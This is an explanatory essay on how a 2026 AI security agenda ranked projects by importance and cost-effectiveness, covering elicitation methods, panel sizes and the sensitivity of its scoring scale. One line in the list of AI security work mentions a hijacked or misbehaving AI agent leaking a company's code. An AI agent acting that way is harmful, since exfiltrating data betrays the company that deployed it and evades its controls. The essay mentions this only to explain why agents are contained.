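# Ranking AI security work by importance and by cost-effectiveness

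## What is being ranked and by which two measures

AI security is the field where cybersecurity and artificial intelligence meet. It has more work than people or money to do it, so experts have tried to rank the work. They can rank projects by how much each one matters or by how much it yields for the effort, and the two rankings can be very different. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives one list of each kind. A national AI deterrence strategy, which would be a United States government policy on how to respond if another state stole or sabotaged American AI systems, ranks first on importance. An AI security resource hub, an open and curated collection of tools, guides and teaching material, ranks first on cost-effectiveness. Neither project appears in the top ten of the other list. Writing the deterrence strategy would take the National Security Council,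 the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments, and the intelligence agencies, while one person or a small team could start the hub.

*AI Security Priorities: A Field-Wide Agenda* (the 2026 agenda) came out in July 2026. Most of its twelve authors work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or at RAND, an American policy research institute. The others come from Watertight AI, Palo Alto Networks, Prometheus, Redwood Research and the Hoover Institution. The agenda sorts its priorities into four themes: strategy and policy; cooperation between government and companies; security engineering; and the control of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. The deterrence strategy and the resource hub both belong to the strategy and policy theme, so subject matter alone can't explain why they top different lists. Irregular's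 *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a wider pattern in which shared resources and protocols lead on cost-effectiveness, while the most important work tends to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

### What AI security covers

Early work on AI security was mostly about fooling or corrupting narrow systems, for instance by altering a picture until an image classifier mislabeled it. Gekker and colleagues define the field much more broadly, as the "security challenges, capabilities, and practices that arise at the intersection of cybersecurity and AI", and list five kinds of work within it.

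- Protecting the valuable parts of AI systems. The threat here is often a person on the payroll: a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.
- Finding out whether AI models add to the risk of cyberattacks. A tester might give a model some widely used software and see whether it can find and exploit a flaw that an attacker would have missed without it.
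- Writing security standards. A standard that tells a company to protect its model "adequately" is of little use to an auditor, who needs specific requirements for encryption, access and network separation that somebody can measure.
- Using AI for defence. AI systems could help to translate old software from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, already has a programme for such translation.
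- Containing AI agents. A company might let an agent read and edit its code but block it from sending anything outside, so that a hijacked or misbehaving agent can't leak the code.

The definition excludes most of the debate about AI's role in national security strategy, although the deterrence project comes close to that debate. Some people use "AI security" to mean the effect of advanced AI on the security of nations. The experts behind the agenda thought this confusion was worth fixing and ranked a standard set of terms ninth for cost-effectiveness.

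The agenda uses four technical terms. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data and code while a processor works on them. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights at that stage, because a system has to decrypt them to run the model. Red-teaming means testing a system's security by attacking it with permission. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a body through which organisations in one sector warn each other about attacks and share what they have learned. Finance, energy and healthcare have ISACs.

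### Importance, cost and cost-effectiveness

Gekker and colleagues define importance as the average expert rating of how significant a priority is for advancing AI security. The definition doesn't include difficulty or how much work others are already doing.

In their usage, cost means effort, which includes money, organisational complexity, the number of parties who have to coordinate, and the difficulty of carrying out the project. For example, the deterrence strategy needs no new technology and might take little money, but several departments with different interests would have to agree on one text, and somebody would have to keep them working on it until they did.

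Cost-effectiveness is a project's importance relative to the effort it requires and the work already under way. A project of middling importance can therefore rank high on cost-effectiveness if it is easy and few people are working on it.

Two invented projects show how the same facts produce opposite rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness. One would build tamper-resistant hardware for storing model weights. The other is a guide that tells companies what to do after an attack on their AI systems. "Harm averted" is in arbitrary units.

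| Invented project | Harm averted | Effort in person-years | Harm averted per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Incident guide | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The hardware is five times as important as the guide but a fifth as cost-effective, so people who agree on all the facts can still rank the two in opposite orders if they use different measures.

The more cost-effective project isn't always the better one to fund first. Suppose a funder can pay for exactly 50 person-years, and half-finished hardware protects nothing. If the funder starts with the guide, which is more cost-effective, it uses 2 person-years, the remaining 48 are too few for the hardware, and the total harm averted is 20. Starting with the hardware averts 100. With 52 person-years the funder could do both, and the order wouldn't matter. A ratio therefore works best for choosing among projects that are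 small next to the budget or can be done in part.

The ratio in the table is also only an average, the total good that a body of work does divided by the total effort that goes into it. Someone deciding where to put the next person-year needs the marginal value, which is what one more unit of money or work adds, given what people are already doing. Suppose a team has finished the incident guide and a second team spends another 2 person-years on a rival guide, which averts only 3 more units of harm because most companies already use the first. The average across both guides is 23 units for 4 person-years, or 5.75 per person-year, which still looks far better than the hardware. But the second team's work adds only 1.5 units per person-year, which is worse than the hardware.

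*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives mass immunisation of children as a real example of this. Immunisation is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor. Gekker and colleagues try to capture this by including existing work in their cost-effectiveness measure. Dividing importance by effort alone would give something closer to average cost-effectiveness.

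### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists had a general method for estimating marginal value long before the 2026 rankings. According to the *ITN framework* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about finding the most effective ways to do good, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours published.

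The scheme has three factors. Scale, which some writers call importance, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra money or work would bring. Neglectedness depends on how little is already going into the problem: the less there is, the larger the proportional increase that one more dollar represents. The EA Forum entry writes each factor as a ratio, in this order:

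good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentage of the problem solved appears in one denominator and one numerator, so it cancels, as does the percentage increase in resources. This leaves good done divided by extra dollars, which is marginal value.

Suppose, for example, that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so each percentage point solved is worth 10. The world spends $10 million a year on it, and doubling that would solve 5% of the problem. If the gain is spread evenly across the doubling, a 1% increase in spending solves 0.05 of a percentage point. One extra dollar is a 0.00001% increase. Multiplying 10, 0.05 and 0.00001 gives 0.000005 units of good per dollar, or 5 units for an extra million dollars. If the world already spent $100 million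 a year and a doubling still solved 5%, an extra million would do half a unit of good, a tenth as much, although the problem would be just as large.

The second case assumes that each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, however much money has already been spent. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns most likely do follow this logarithmic pattern, because people take the best opportunities first. The units cancel whether or not the assumption holds. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains, the product of the three factors gives the marginal value whatever the shape of the returns curve, but for the same reason it doesn't predict how future work will go.

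Some security work probably doesn't follow the logarithmic pattern. An information-sharing centre with two members has little to share, and the tenth member may well add more than the second. For problems with constant or increasing returns, the EA Forum entry points to a later scheme by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of additional work.

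Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because it requires a judgement about work that nobody has done yet. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* says that doubling the resources might remove 10 to 100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow. Cotton-Barratt separates tasks that are only expensive from tasks of unknown difficulty. An analyst could produce a fair estimate of the cost of giving every child a laptop, but when nobody knows how hard a problem is, any cost estimate is a guess. AI security includes both kinds of task. A competent editor could estimate the work in a resource hub, but Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that some methods for auditing AI systems depend on technical breakthroughs that haven't happened.

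People usually apply the scheme to whole causes, such as pandemics or global health, but 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* recommends the same steps for comparing projects within one area. The measures in the 2026 agenda resemble the three factors. Importance corresponds roughly to scale, and the amount of existing work on a priority corresponds roughly to neglectedness. Effort takes the place of tractability, though effort is the difficulty of finishing a project, while tractability is the progress that an extra dollar brings.

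80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and this weakness carries over to ranking the agenda's priorities. For example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. The agenda's priorities also differ in breadth. "Public-private partnerships" covers secure computing sites, shared expertise, long-term research, regulation and government subsidies, while the taxonomy project is mainly about agreeing on terms. If the partnerships were split into five entries, one of them might rank much higher on the cost-effectiveness list.

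### Who uses such rankings

Foundations use these criteria to decide which fields to enter. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a process that starts with a quick look at a cause, moves to a longer investigation if the cause seems promising, and ends with a dedicated fund and a person to run it. One result was a fund for reducing lead exposure, which began in 2024. Lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year, yet before the fund began, philanthropy spent only about $10–15 million a year on it. The foundation now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, because problems that looked hopeless sometimes became tractable a few years later. A funder with that experience might reconsider the deterrence strategy despite its difficulty.

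Other funders care less about exact order. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, uses its cost-effectiveness estimates mainly to see whether programmes meet its funding threshold, rather than to rank those that do. It says that nobody should take the estimates literally.

Governments, by contrast, must decide where to create an office, a law or a budget line. The importance list is the natural starting point, since only governments can take responsibility for some of the work on it. For example, no US office is currently in charge of extending deterrence policy to AI, according to Gekker and colleagues, and only officials in the relevant posts could lead that work.

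AI companies choose which protections to build and with whom. OpenAI is working with Microsoft on confidential computing, and Anthropic is working with Amazon. A company's priorities may reasonably differ from the public's, because the company pays for each extra layer of security while much of the national security benefit goes to everyone else.

People choosing a career need to consider personal fit, which 80,000 Hours adds to the other three factors, arguing that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. If that is even roughly right, fit can easily matter more than a difference of a few places in a ranking. A newcomer also doesn't have to take on a whole project. Only senior officials can finish the deterrence strategy, but a researcher at a university or think tank could already give them a starting point by working out what level of response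 each kind of attack should draw.

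## Who drew up the list and who rated it

Fourteen people rated how important each project in the 2026 agenda was, and seven others rated how much effort it would take. Researchers at Irregular and RAND wrote the first version of the list, ran the sessions and did the calculations. Gekker and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix.

### From five interviews to 68 projects

The team invited 30 people to a first round of interviews about what work might belong on the list, and interviewed five of them. One worked for the US government, one for the British government, one in industry and two in the nonprofit sector. Each call took about an hour. Nobody recorded the calls, so the interviewers' notes are the only record of what the five said. Two researchers read the notes for recurring themes but did not formally code them, which would have meant labeling each statement and comparing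 the labels. Gekker and colleagues write that these themes "informed" a preliminary list of 60 projects. It is unclear how many of the 60 came from the interviewees and how many from the researchers.

The researchers then sent the list, with background reading and rating instructions, to the 14 experts who would attend a workshop. Seven worked in industry, four in government and three in civil society, and none was paid to take part. In small groups, each with a trained facilitator and a notetaker, they proposed more projects. After the researchers merged duplicates, the list had 68 projects, eight more than before. The participants then rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5 on their own and afterwards explained their reasons to their group. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it.

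Participants could leave a project unrated, and for some projects the published averages show how many did. The researchers converted every rating to a whole number before averaging, so the average times the number of raters must also be a whole number, apart from rounding. The deterrence strategy came first with an average of 46.89. Nine is the only number of raters up to fourteen that fits this score (9 × 46.89 = 422.01), so five of the fourteen participants did not rate it. By the same calculation, thirteen people rated the tamper-resistant hardware for model weights, which scored 35.54.

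Someone who knows chips but not foreign policy can reasonably leave a rating blank. But the top scores are close together, and with nine raters, one more rating can change the order. If a tenth person had given the deterrence strategy 4 out of 5, which converts to 10 points, its average would have fallen to 43.2 and it would have ranked third.

For the effort ratings, the team sent about 20 invitations and seven people took part, including some who had been unable to attend the workshop. Each joined a video call of about an hour, read a scoring guide and scored the projects during the call. A facilitator could explain what a project meant but couldn't offer an opinion on it. With 68 projects to score, raters had less than a minute for each. An experienced person can form a first impression in that time, but can hardly think through how several government departments would come to agree on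 a deterrence strategy.

The advantage of using separate panels is that nobody could rate the same project as both vital and easy. Somebody keen on a project may be tempted to do that, and both ratings would push it up the cost-effectiveness list.

Twenty-five of the 30 people the team approached in the first round gave no interview, and about 13 of the 20 it approached for effort ratings gave none. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through professional networks may have skewed the sample. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) raise the same concern about panels that rank health research. They write that people who agree to take part may differ from people who don't, and call this potentially very important but difficult to study.

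### How the shape of the list moves the ranks

The number of projects on a list depends on how its makers divide the work. The workshop rated government support for the security of AI labs as at least three projects: sharing threat intelligence with the labs (which scored 46.75 for importance), public-private partnerships (38.50), and background checks for staff in sensitive roles (24.20). The table compares the published ranking with the ranking that results from merging these three into one entry with their average score, 36.48.

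| Rank on importance | Separate entries, as rated | Three government entries averaged into one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterrence strategy (46.89) | Deterrence strategy (46.89) |
| 2 | Intelligence sharing with labs (46.75) | Permission frameworks for agents (46.00) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents (46.00) | Confidential computing (42.73) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | Secure code generation (41.00) |
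| 5 | Secure code generation (41.00) | Organisations for sharing information (37.89) |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships (38.50) | Auditing protocols (36.83) |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information (37.89) | Government support for AI labs (36.48) |

The experts' ratings are the same in both columns, yet government support drops from holding two of the top six places to holding seventh place. A panel that rated it as a single project might well have scored it above the average of its parts, perhaps as high as the best of them. Even then, it would have held one place instead of two, and another project would have moved into the top ten.

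The team did make a change of this kind after the scoring. It merged intelligence sharing with two other entries, one on organisations for sharing information and one on protocols for reporting incidents, into one priority called information and incident sharing. In the published lists, this priority ranks second on importance, where intelligence sharing had ranked, and sixth on cost-effectiveness, based on the incident-reporting protocols. It therefore has the highest position that any of its parts could give it on each list. If the team had averaged the three scores instead, the merged priority would have ranked fifth on importance, with 39.05, and fallen out of the top ten on cost-effectiveness, with about 0.27.

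The merger also freed a place on the importance list, so the risk management framework for AI agents moved up from eleventh to tenth. The published cost-effectiveness list also differs from the raw scores by leaving out auditing protocols, which had the second-highest score (1.74), and including background checks, which came eleventh. Gekker and colleagues say they wanted a final set of eighteen different priorities with both measures fairly represented. That is a sensible way to plan chapters, but the raw scores are a better guide to the ranking itself.

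Splitting an entry can also change the ratings people give. Asked "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?", someone with no forecast may start from even odds, because the answer is either yes or no. Asked which day will be hottest, the same person may start from a one in seven chance for Sunday. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the estimate depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which people's estimates leaned towards giving every listed possibility the same probability. Knowing the subject weakened the effect, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four earlier experiments with 603 people and mostly found the effect again, though weaker. They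 found no consistent support for it in the experiment where people made a choice instead of estimating a probability.

People make a related error when they divide up weights. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, asked local residents and university students to weigh the considerations in regulating a lake and river system. Nearly all the residents gave a consideration more total weight in proportion to the number of parts the researchers had split it into. The study tested whether instruction and training could prevent this, and most students avoided it. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little. Group averages are poor evidence about any one person, though, because averages over many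 people drift towards even weights anyway, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*.

These experiments apply only loosely to the agenda. The workshop participants scored each project separately rather than dividing a fixed total, so they had no reason to start from equal shares. Splitting may have affected their ratings, and it certainly affected the ranks.

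### Companies with a stake in the result

Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, model evaluations, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the company and own equity in it. The agenda's disclosure statement lists four of the eighteen priorities that could expand Irregular's market: specifications for red-teaming, auditing protocols, security standards and public-private partnerships. Another author, Everett Smith, worked on the agenda at RAND and is a co-founder of Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The statement links his company to the risk management framework for agents, permission frameworks, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system can't do a certain thing), which brings the total to seven priorities.

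Having a stake in the results doesn't make them wrong. People who think AI systems need tougher testing are likely to start companies that do it, and auditors often know best how an audit can fail. The statement doesn't link either company to the two projects at the top of the lists, the deterrence strategy and the resource hub.

If these interests had an effect, it is more likely to be in the list and its wording than in the arithmetic, which anyone can check. Irregular's researchers helped to design the interview questions and the workshop, and researchers from the project merged the duplicate entries. Some of the authors had also worked on the question before. AI Security Forum's *Workshops* page lists a session by Lahav and Sella Nevo of RAND on prioritising gaps in the field, from when Irregular was called Pattern Labs. The raters may have had interests too. The published tables give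 their sectors and areas of expertise but not their employers, so a reader can't tell whether any of the seven industry participants sell audits. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, which reviews procedures of this kind, acknowledges that one person often has several roles, but recommends that organisers specify the roles clearly, as the agenda's disclosure does, and keep biases of motive to a minimum.

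Gekker and colleagues disclosed the conflicts of interest among them and had the paper independently reviewed. The reviewers worked under RAND's quality-assurance process, had no financial interest in the recommendations, and received the full disclosure statement before they read the paper. They had to judge whether the interviews, the workshop or the scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues also say, without citing a study, that research shows reviewers look harder when they know about conflicts.

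A reviewer can ask the authors to soften a claim, drop a weak recommendation or recalculate the ranking without a disputed project. But the reviewers came in after the ratings were made, so they couldn't find out how the 14 participants would have rated a project that never reached the list, or a differently worded version of one that did. Nobody could compare the list of 60 with recordings of the interviews either, because there weren't any. Publishing the ratings by sector would help, because readers could then see whether industry participants rated auditing higher than officials did.

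### Other ways to collect expert judgements

Structured elicitation uses fixed procedures to collect and combine expert judgements in ways that reduce known errors. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) bases the case for it on psychologists' finding that people don't give accurate probabilities when simply asked for a number. An expert may have an interest in a particular answer, may merely adjust an earlier figure, or may think an event more likely because a memorable case comes to mind. The last of these could easily affect a security panel soon after a well-publicised theft.

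Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the planned number is reached. Suppose six people rate a hardware project as easy and a seventh rates it as very hard, because she knows that a new chip takes years to design. With only one round, her answer shifts the average a little. In a second round, the others can read her reason and change their own scores, without knowing how senior she is.

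The **IDEA protocol** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer relative of Delphi. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to rank a list of emerging issues, which makes it a close parallel to the agenda. Participants submitted issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them privately again. They did not have to agree, and the organisers combined the second scores mathematically. When experts estimate a quantity, as in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, they also give lower and upper bounds with their best guess, which is meant to curb overconfidence.

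The evidence for IDEA is encouraging, though some of it comes from the protocol's developers. The bioengineering study cites early results in which IDEA did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, which draws on its writers' experience of developing IDEA, reports that it has helped groups predict which research findings would replicate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, demonstrate it in natural resource management, where they say informal and largely untested methods are still common. Researchers can score a prediction about replication by checking whether the experiment replicates, but no such check exists for a rating of importance. The results therefore carry over to the agenda only if discussion helps with both kinds of judgement.

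The agenda's workshop did about half of what IDEA requires. Participants rated privately and then discussed their reasons, but Gekker and colleagues report no second rating. If an official explained to her group why a threat of sanctions would be hard to carry out, listeners who then thought less of the deterrence strategy couldn't lower their scores. Because participants rated first, nobody's scores reflect pressure from a confident colleague. A second private rating would have taken perhaps another hour, and it would have kept most of that advantage while letting participants use what they had learned. The seven effort raters could revise their scores before the call ended, but they never heard each other's reasons.

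Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Before the real questions, experts answer questions from their own field to which the analysts know the answers. If an expert gives ten ranges, each with a stated 90% chance of containing the true figure, about nine should contain it. If only four do, the expert gets little or no weight. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight. One reason to test experts is that, according to the replicability study, more confident people are no more accurate on average.

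The agenda gave its seven raters equal weight. The team had little choice for importance, since there are no known answers to test raters on. For effort, though, the team could have asked them how many person-years some finished security projects took, and given more weight to those who came close. With seven people and an hour each, this might not have been worth the trouble, and poor test questions could have given the most weight to the wrong person.

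The method closest in purpose to the agenda comes from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which received World Bank funding in 2005 to work out how to choose among health research projects. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) describes the procedure, whose development Rudan led. The organisers first define the context: the population, the disease burden, the region, the time scale and the funder's attitude to risk. They then choose criteria, normally five: whether the research can answer its question, whether the result would be effective, whether health services could deliver it, the most disease it could prevent, and whether it would reach the people who most need it.

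Dozens of experts propose ideas, and the organisers merge duplicates. The experts then judge each idea against five criteria, answering yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5) for each, or leaving it blank. If 40 people answer a question and 24 choose yes, 8 are undecided and 8 choose no, the idea scores 28 out of 40, or 70%, on that criterion. Its overall score is normally the average of its scores on the five criteria.

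CHNRI also deals with splitting and merging. It sorts ideas by breadth into research fields, programmes of up to about five years, and questions narrow enough for a single paper, so that organisers can compare ideas of similar breadth. Gekker and colleagues report no such rule, and on their list a whole research field, secure code generation, is ranked against incident response recommendations that could fit in one document. The agenda's single importance rating also leaves more to each rater's judgement than CHNRI's five questions do. One person might rate the deterrence strategy on the damage a theft would do, and another on the chance that threatening sanctions would prevent one.

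The best evidence on how many raters such an exercise needs comes from Yoshida and colleagues. They took the scores that 91 raters had given to 205 ideas about newborn health, drew 1,000 random samples at each of several panel sizes, and compared each sample's top 20 with the full panel's. The typical sample of 15 raters reproduced 12 of the 20, and the typical sample of 55 reproduced 15. Adding more raters made little difference. Two lists of 20 drawn at random would share about two ideas. The typical correlation between a sample's ranking of all 205 ideas and the full panel's reached 0.95 at 45 raters, where 1 would mean an identical order.

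On that evidence, the agenda's panels were small. If its 14 importance raters behaved like the health scorers, a much larger panel would replace about four of their top ten. This estimate is rough because the health experts answered five simple questions about each idea, while the agenda's experts gave one rating on a five-point scale. Some of CHNRI's own early panels were as small or smaller. Rudan (2025) recalls in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* that the first exercise, in South Africa, had six scorers for 63 ideas, and that a later series for the World Health Organization had between 13 and 45.

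Yoshida and colleagues drew every sample from the same 91 people, so a stable ranking could still be wrong. The choice of people may matter as much as their number. In the newborn-health exercise, the 61 researchers and the 30 other participants shared only 10 of their top 20 ideas, though chance would produce some of that difference in groups this small. Scorers in poorer countries were also more optimistic than those in rich ones, with a median total score of 72 against 57. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015*, which used the CHNRI method, acknowledges that good ideas may never have reached the list and that the conclusions represent the opinion of a limited group.

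Some recent CHNRI exercises publish a margin of error for each score. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, which had 42 scorers, gives 95% confidence intervals. Gekker and colleagues publish the standard deviation of the ratings for each leading project, which measures how far the experts disagreed. They give no intervals to show which neighbouring ranks are too close to separate.

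## How expert ratings become an importance score

The workshop participants rated projects from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues replaced every rating with a new number: −10 for a 1, 0 for a 2, 1 for a 3, 10 for a 4 and 100 for a 5. They then took the mean of the new numbers for each project, leaving out anyone who hadn't rated it. This conversion is why the deterrence strategy has an importance score of 46.89, even though the highest rating was 5.

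For each rating, the researchers chose a number that they thought reflected its description in the scoring guide participants received. The methods appendix doesn't quote these descriptions, so a reader can't check whether participants who chose 5 over 4 meant that a project was ten times as important.

Written in terms of the share of raters who gave each rating, the calculation is:

importance score = 100 × share of 5s + 10 × share of 4s + share of 3s − 10 × share of 1s

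If three of ten people give a project a 5 and seven give it a 4, the 5s contribute 30 points and the 4s contribute 7, for a score of 37. If those seven had given it a 2 instead, the score would be 30. The importance score of a leading project is therefore roughly the percentage of raters who gave it a 5, plus a few points.

### Working back from the scores to the ratings

The agenda gives only average ratings, but for the leading projects you can work out the individual ratings. Nine people rated the deterrence strategy, so multiplying its average by nine gives a total of 422 on the converted scale. Four 5s account for 400 of that, and the other five ratings must be two 4s, two 3s and one 2 to make up the remaining 22. The standard deviation of these nine converted ratings is 47.63, which exactly matches the published figure.

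That check matters more for permission frameworks for AI agents, because several sets of ratings would produce their score of 46.00. Ten raters giving four 5s and six 4s would produce it, with a standard deviation of 44.09. So would fourteen raters giving six 5s, four 4s and four 3s, with a standard deviation of 46.89. The published standard deviation is 45.74, which fits twelve raters who gave five 5s, five 4s and two 3s.

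The table applies the same method to the ten projects that scored highest before the team merged any entries. None of them received a rating of 1. The last three columns are calculations from the published figures.

| Rank | Project | Importance score | Number of 5s, 4s, 3s and 2s | Share of raters giving a 5 | Average on the 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 44% | 4.00 |
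| 2 | Intelligence sharing with AI labs | 46.75 | 5, 6, 1, 0 | 42% | 4.33 |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 42% | 4.25 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | 4, 7, 0, 0 | 36% | 4.36 |
| 5 | Secure code generation | 41.00 | 4, 5, 1, 1 | 36% | 4.09 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | 4, 6, 2, 0 | 33% | 4.17 |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information | 37.89 | 3, 4, 1, 1 | 33% | 4.00 |
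| 8 | Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 33% | 3.83 |
| 9 | Tamper-resistant hardware for weights | 35.54 | 4, 6, 2, 1 | 31% | 4.00 |
| 10 | Formal verification | 35.20 | 3, 5, 2, 0 | 30% | 4.10 |

The reconstruction matches all ten published standard deviations on the converted scale, but only three on the original 1 to 5 scale. The other seven differ, often by about 0.02 and at most by about 0.05. For example, the reconstructed ratings for secure code generation have a standard deviation of 0.94, but the published figure is 0.99. In all seven cases, leaving out a single rating gives the published figure, so one person's answers may have been missing when the team did that calculation. This error, if there was one, doesn't affect the scores. For partnerships, six raters in the same proportions would fit as well as twelve, but the share of 5s and the average would be the same.

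Ranking the ten projects by their share of 5s alone would give the published order, with a few ties. These projects received 111 ratings, of which the forty 5s account for 89% of the total points and the fifty 4s for 11%. Further down the list, 5s account for an even larger share. The resource hub, for example, received a single 5, which makes up nearly all of its score of 8.75.

### How much one rater can change

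On a panel of twelve, one rater who changes a 4 to a 5 adds 7.5 points to a project's score. Changing a 3 to a 4 adds 0.75, and changing a 2 to a 3 adds less than 0.1. The scores of the top five projects all lie within 5.9 points of each other, so one rater's choice between "important" and "very important" can change their order.

If one of the four people who gave the deterrence strategy a 5 had given it a 4, its score would have been 36.89 and it would have ranked seventh. If one of the five people who gave formal verification a 4 had given it a 5, it would have risen from tenth to fourth. One-point differences like these are ordinary, because someone who thinks a project is somewhere between a 4 and a 5 has to pick one, and might pick the other a week later.

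A rough margin of error also casts doubt on the order. Suppose the nine people who rated the deterrence strategy were a random sample from a larger pool of experts. Given the spread of their converted ratings, their average would typically differ from the larger pool's by about 17 points, which is more than the 11.7 points between first and tenth place. This comparison somewhat overstates the doubt about the order, because many people rated several projects, and a generous rater raises the scores of all the projects she rates. But not everyone rated every project, so if some participants gave 5s more readily than others, part of the difference between two scores comes from who skipped which project. The team could have reduced this effect by adjusting for how generously each person rated overall.

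Such closeness at the top is common when experts judge many things at once. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) found that reviewers for a large machine-learning conference could separate good papers from weak ones more easily than they could rank the good ones. Their rankings disagreed with the final decisions in 16–17% of comparisons across all papers, but in 27–28% of comparisons among the top papers.

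Ranking the projects directly would have avoided the conversion, but 68 is too many to rank. The same paper cites earlier work in which people gave unstable, inconsistent answers when ranking 18 values by importance, and other work that warns against asking people to rank more than a handful of statements. Participants could have rated the whole list and then ranked their own top five. That would have taken little extra time and provided more information about the part of the list where the scores are closest.

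### The case for a steep scale

Projects may differ in importance by much more than a scale with equal steps can show. If a 5 counts only five times as much as a 1, a participant who thinks protecting model weights matters fifty times as much as agreeing on terminology can't record that.

80,000 Hours faced the same difficulty when it scored world problems. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on factory farming, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. The organisation therefore uses a logarithmic scale, where a two-point increase means ten times more. Krisper (2021) makes a similar point about risks in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Real processes often grow quadratically or exponentially, and a scale from 0 to 100 with steps of 0.1 would need 1,000 levels to cover the range that a logarithmic scale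 covers with four.

The ranking also depends on how steep the logarithmic scale is. On the 80,000 Hours scale, one point means a factor of about 3.2. Applying that factor to the reconstructed ratings puts intelligence sharing first and the deterrence strategy fourth. The steps at the top of the agenda's scale are three times as large, and the deterrence strategy's first place depends on that. If the values of the lower ratings stay the same, the deterrence strategy beats intelligence sharing only when a 5 is worth more than 9.5 times a 4, and the team set that ratio at 10.

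On the plain 1 to 5 averages, confidential computing ranks first of the ten projects at 4.36, and intelligence sharing is second at 4.33. The deterrence strategy averages 4.00, and only auditing protocols average lower. If every rater had given a project a 4, it would also average 4.00, but it would score 10 on the converted scale, where the deterrence strategy scores 46.89.

The published order depends on how the ratings are averaged as well as on the tenfold steps. Averaging the original ratings, before converting them, amounts to averaging orders of magnitude. If a 4 means 10 and a 5 means 100, the deterrence strategy's average of 4.00 corresponds to an importance of 10, and confidential computing's 4.36 corresponds to about 23. Averaging the converted numbers makes sense for a funder who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants the greatest expected benefit, since a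 44% chance that something is vital is worth a lot. Averaging orders of magnitude gives a few enthusiasts much less influence, which makes sense if they are probably exaggerating. Even if a scoring guide justified the tenfold steps, a funder would still have to choose between these averages.

### Labels and measurements

The main objection to the conversion is that it treats verbal judgements as measurements. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whom Krisper follows, sorted scales by the arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale, such as school grades or places in a race, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as time, differences are also meaningful. On a ratio scale, such as weight, one thing can also be ten times another. The agenda starts with ordinal ratings and treats the resulting scores as if they were on a ratio scale.

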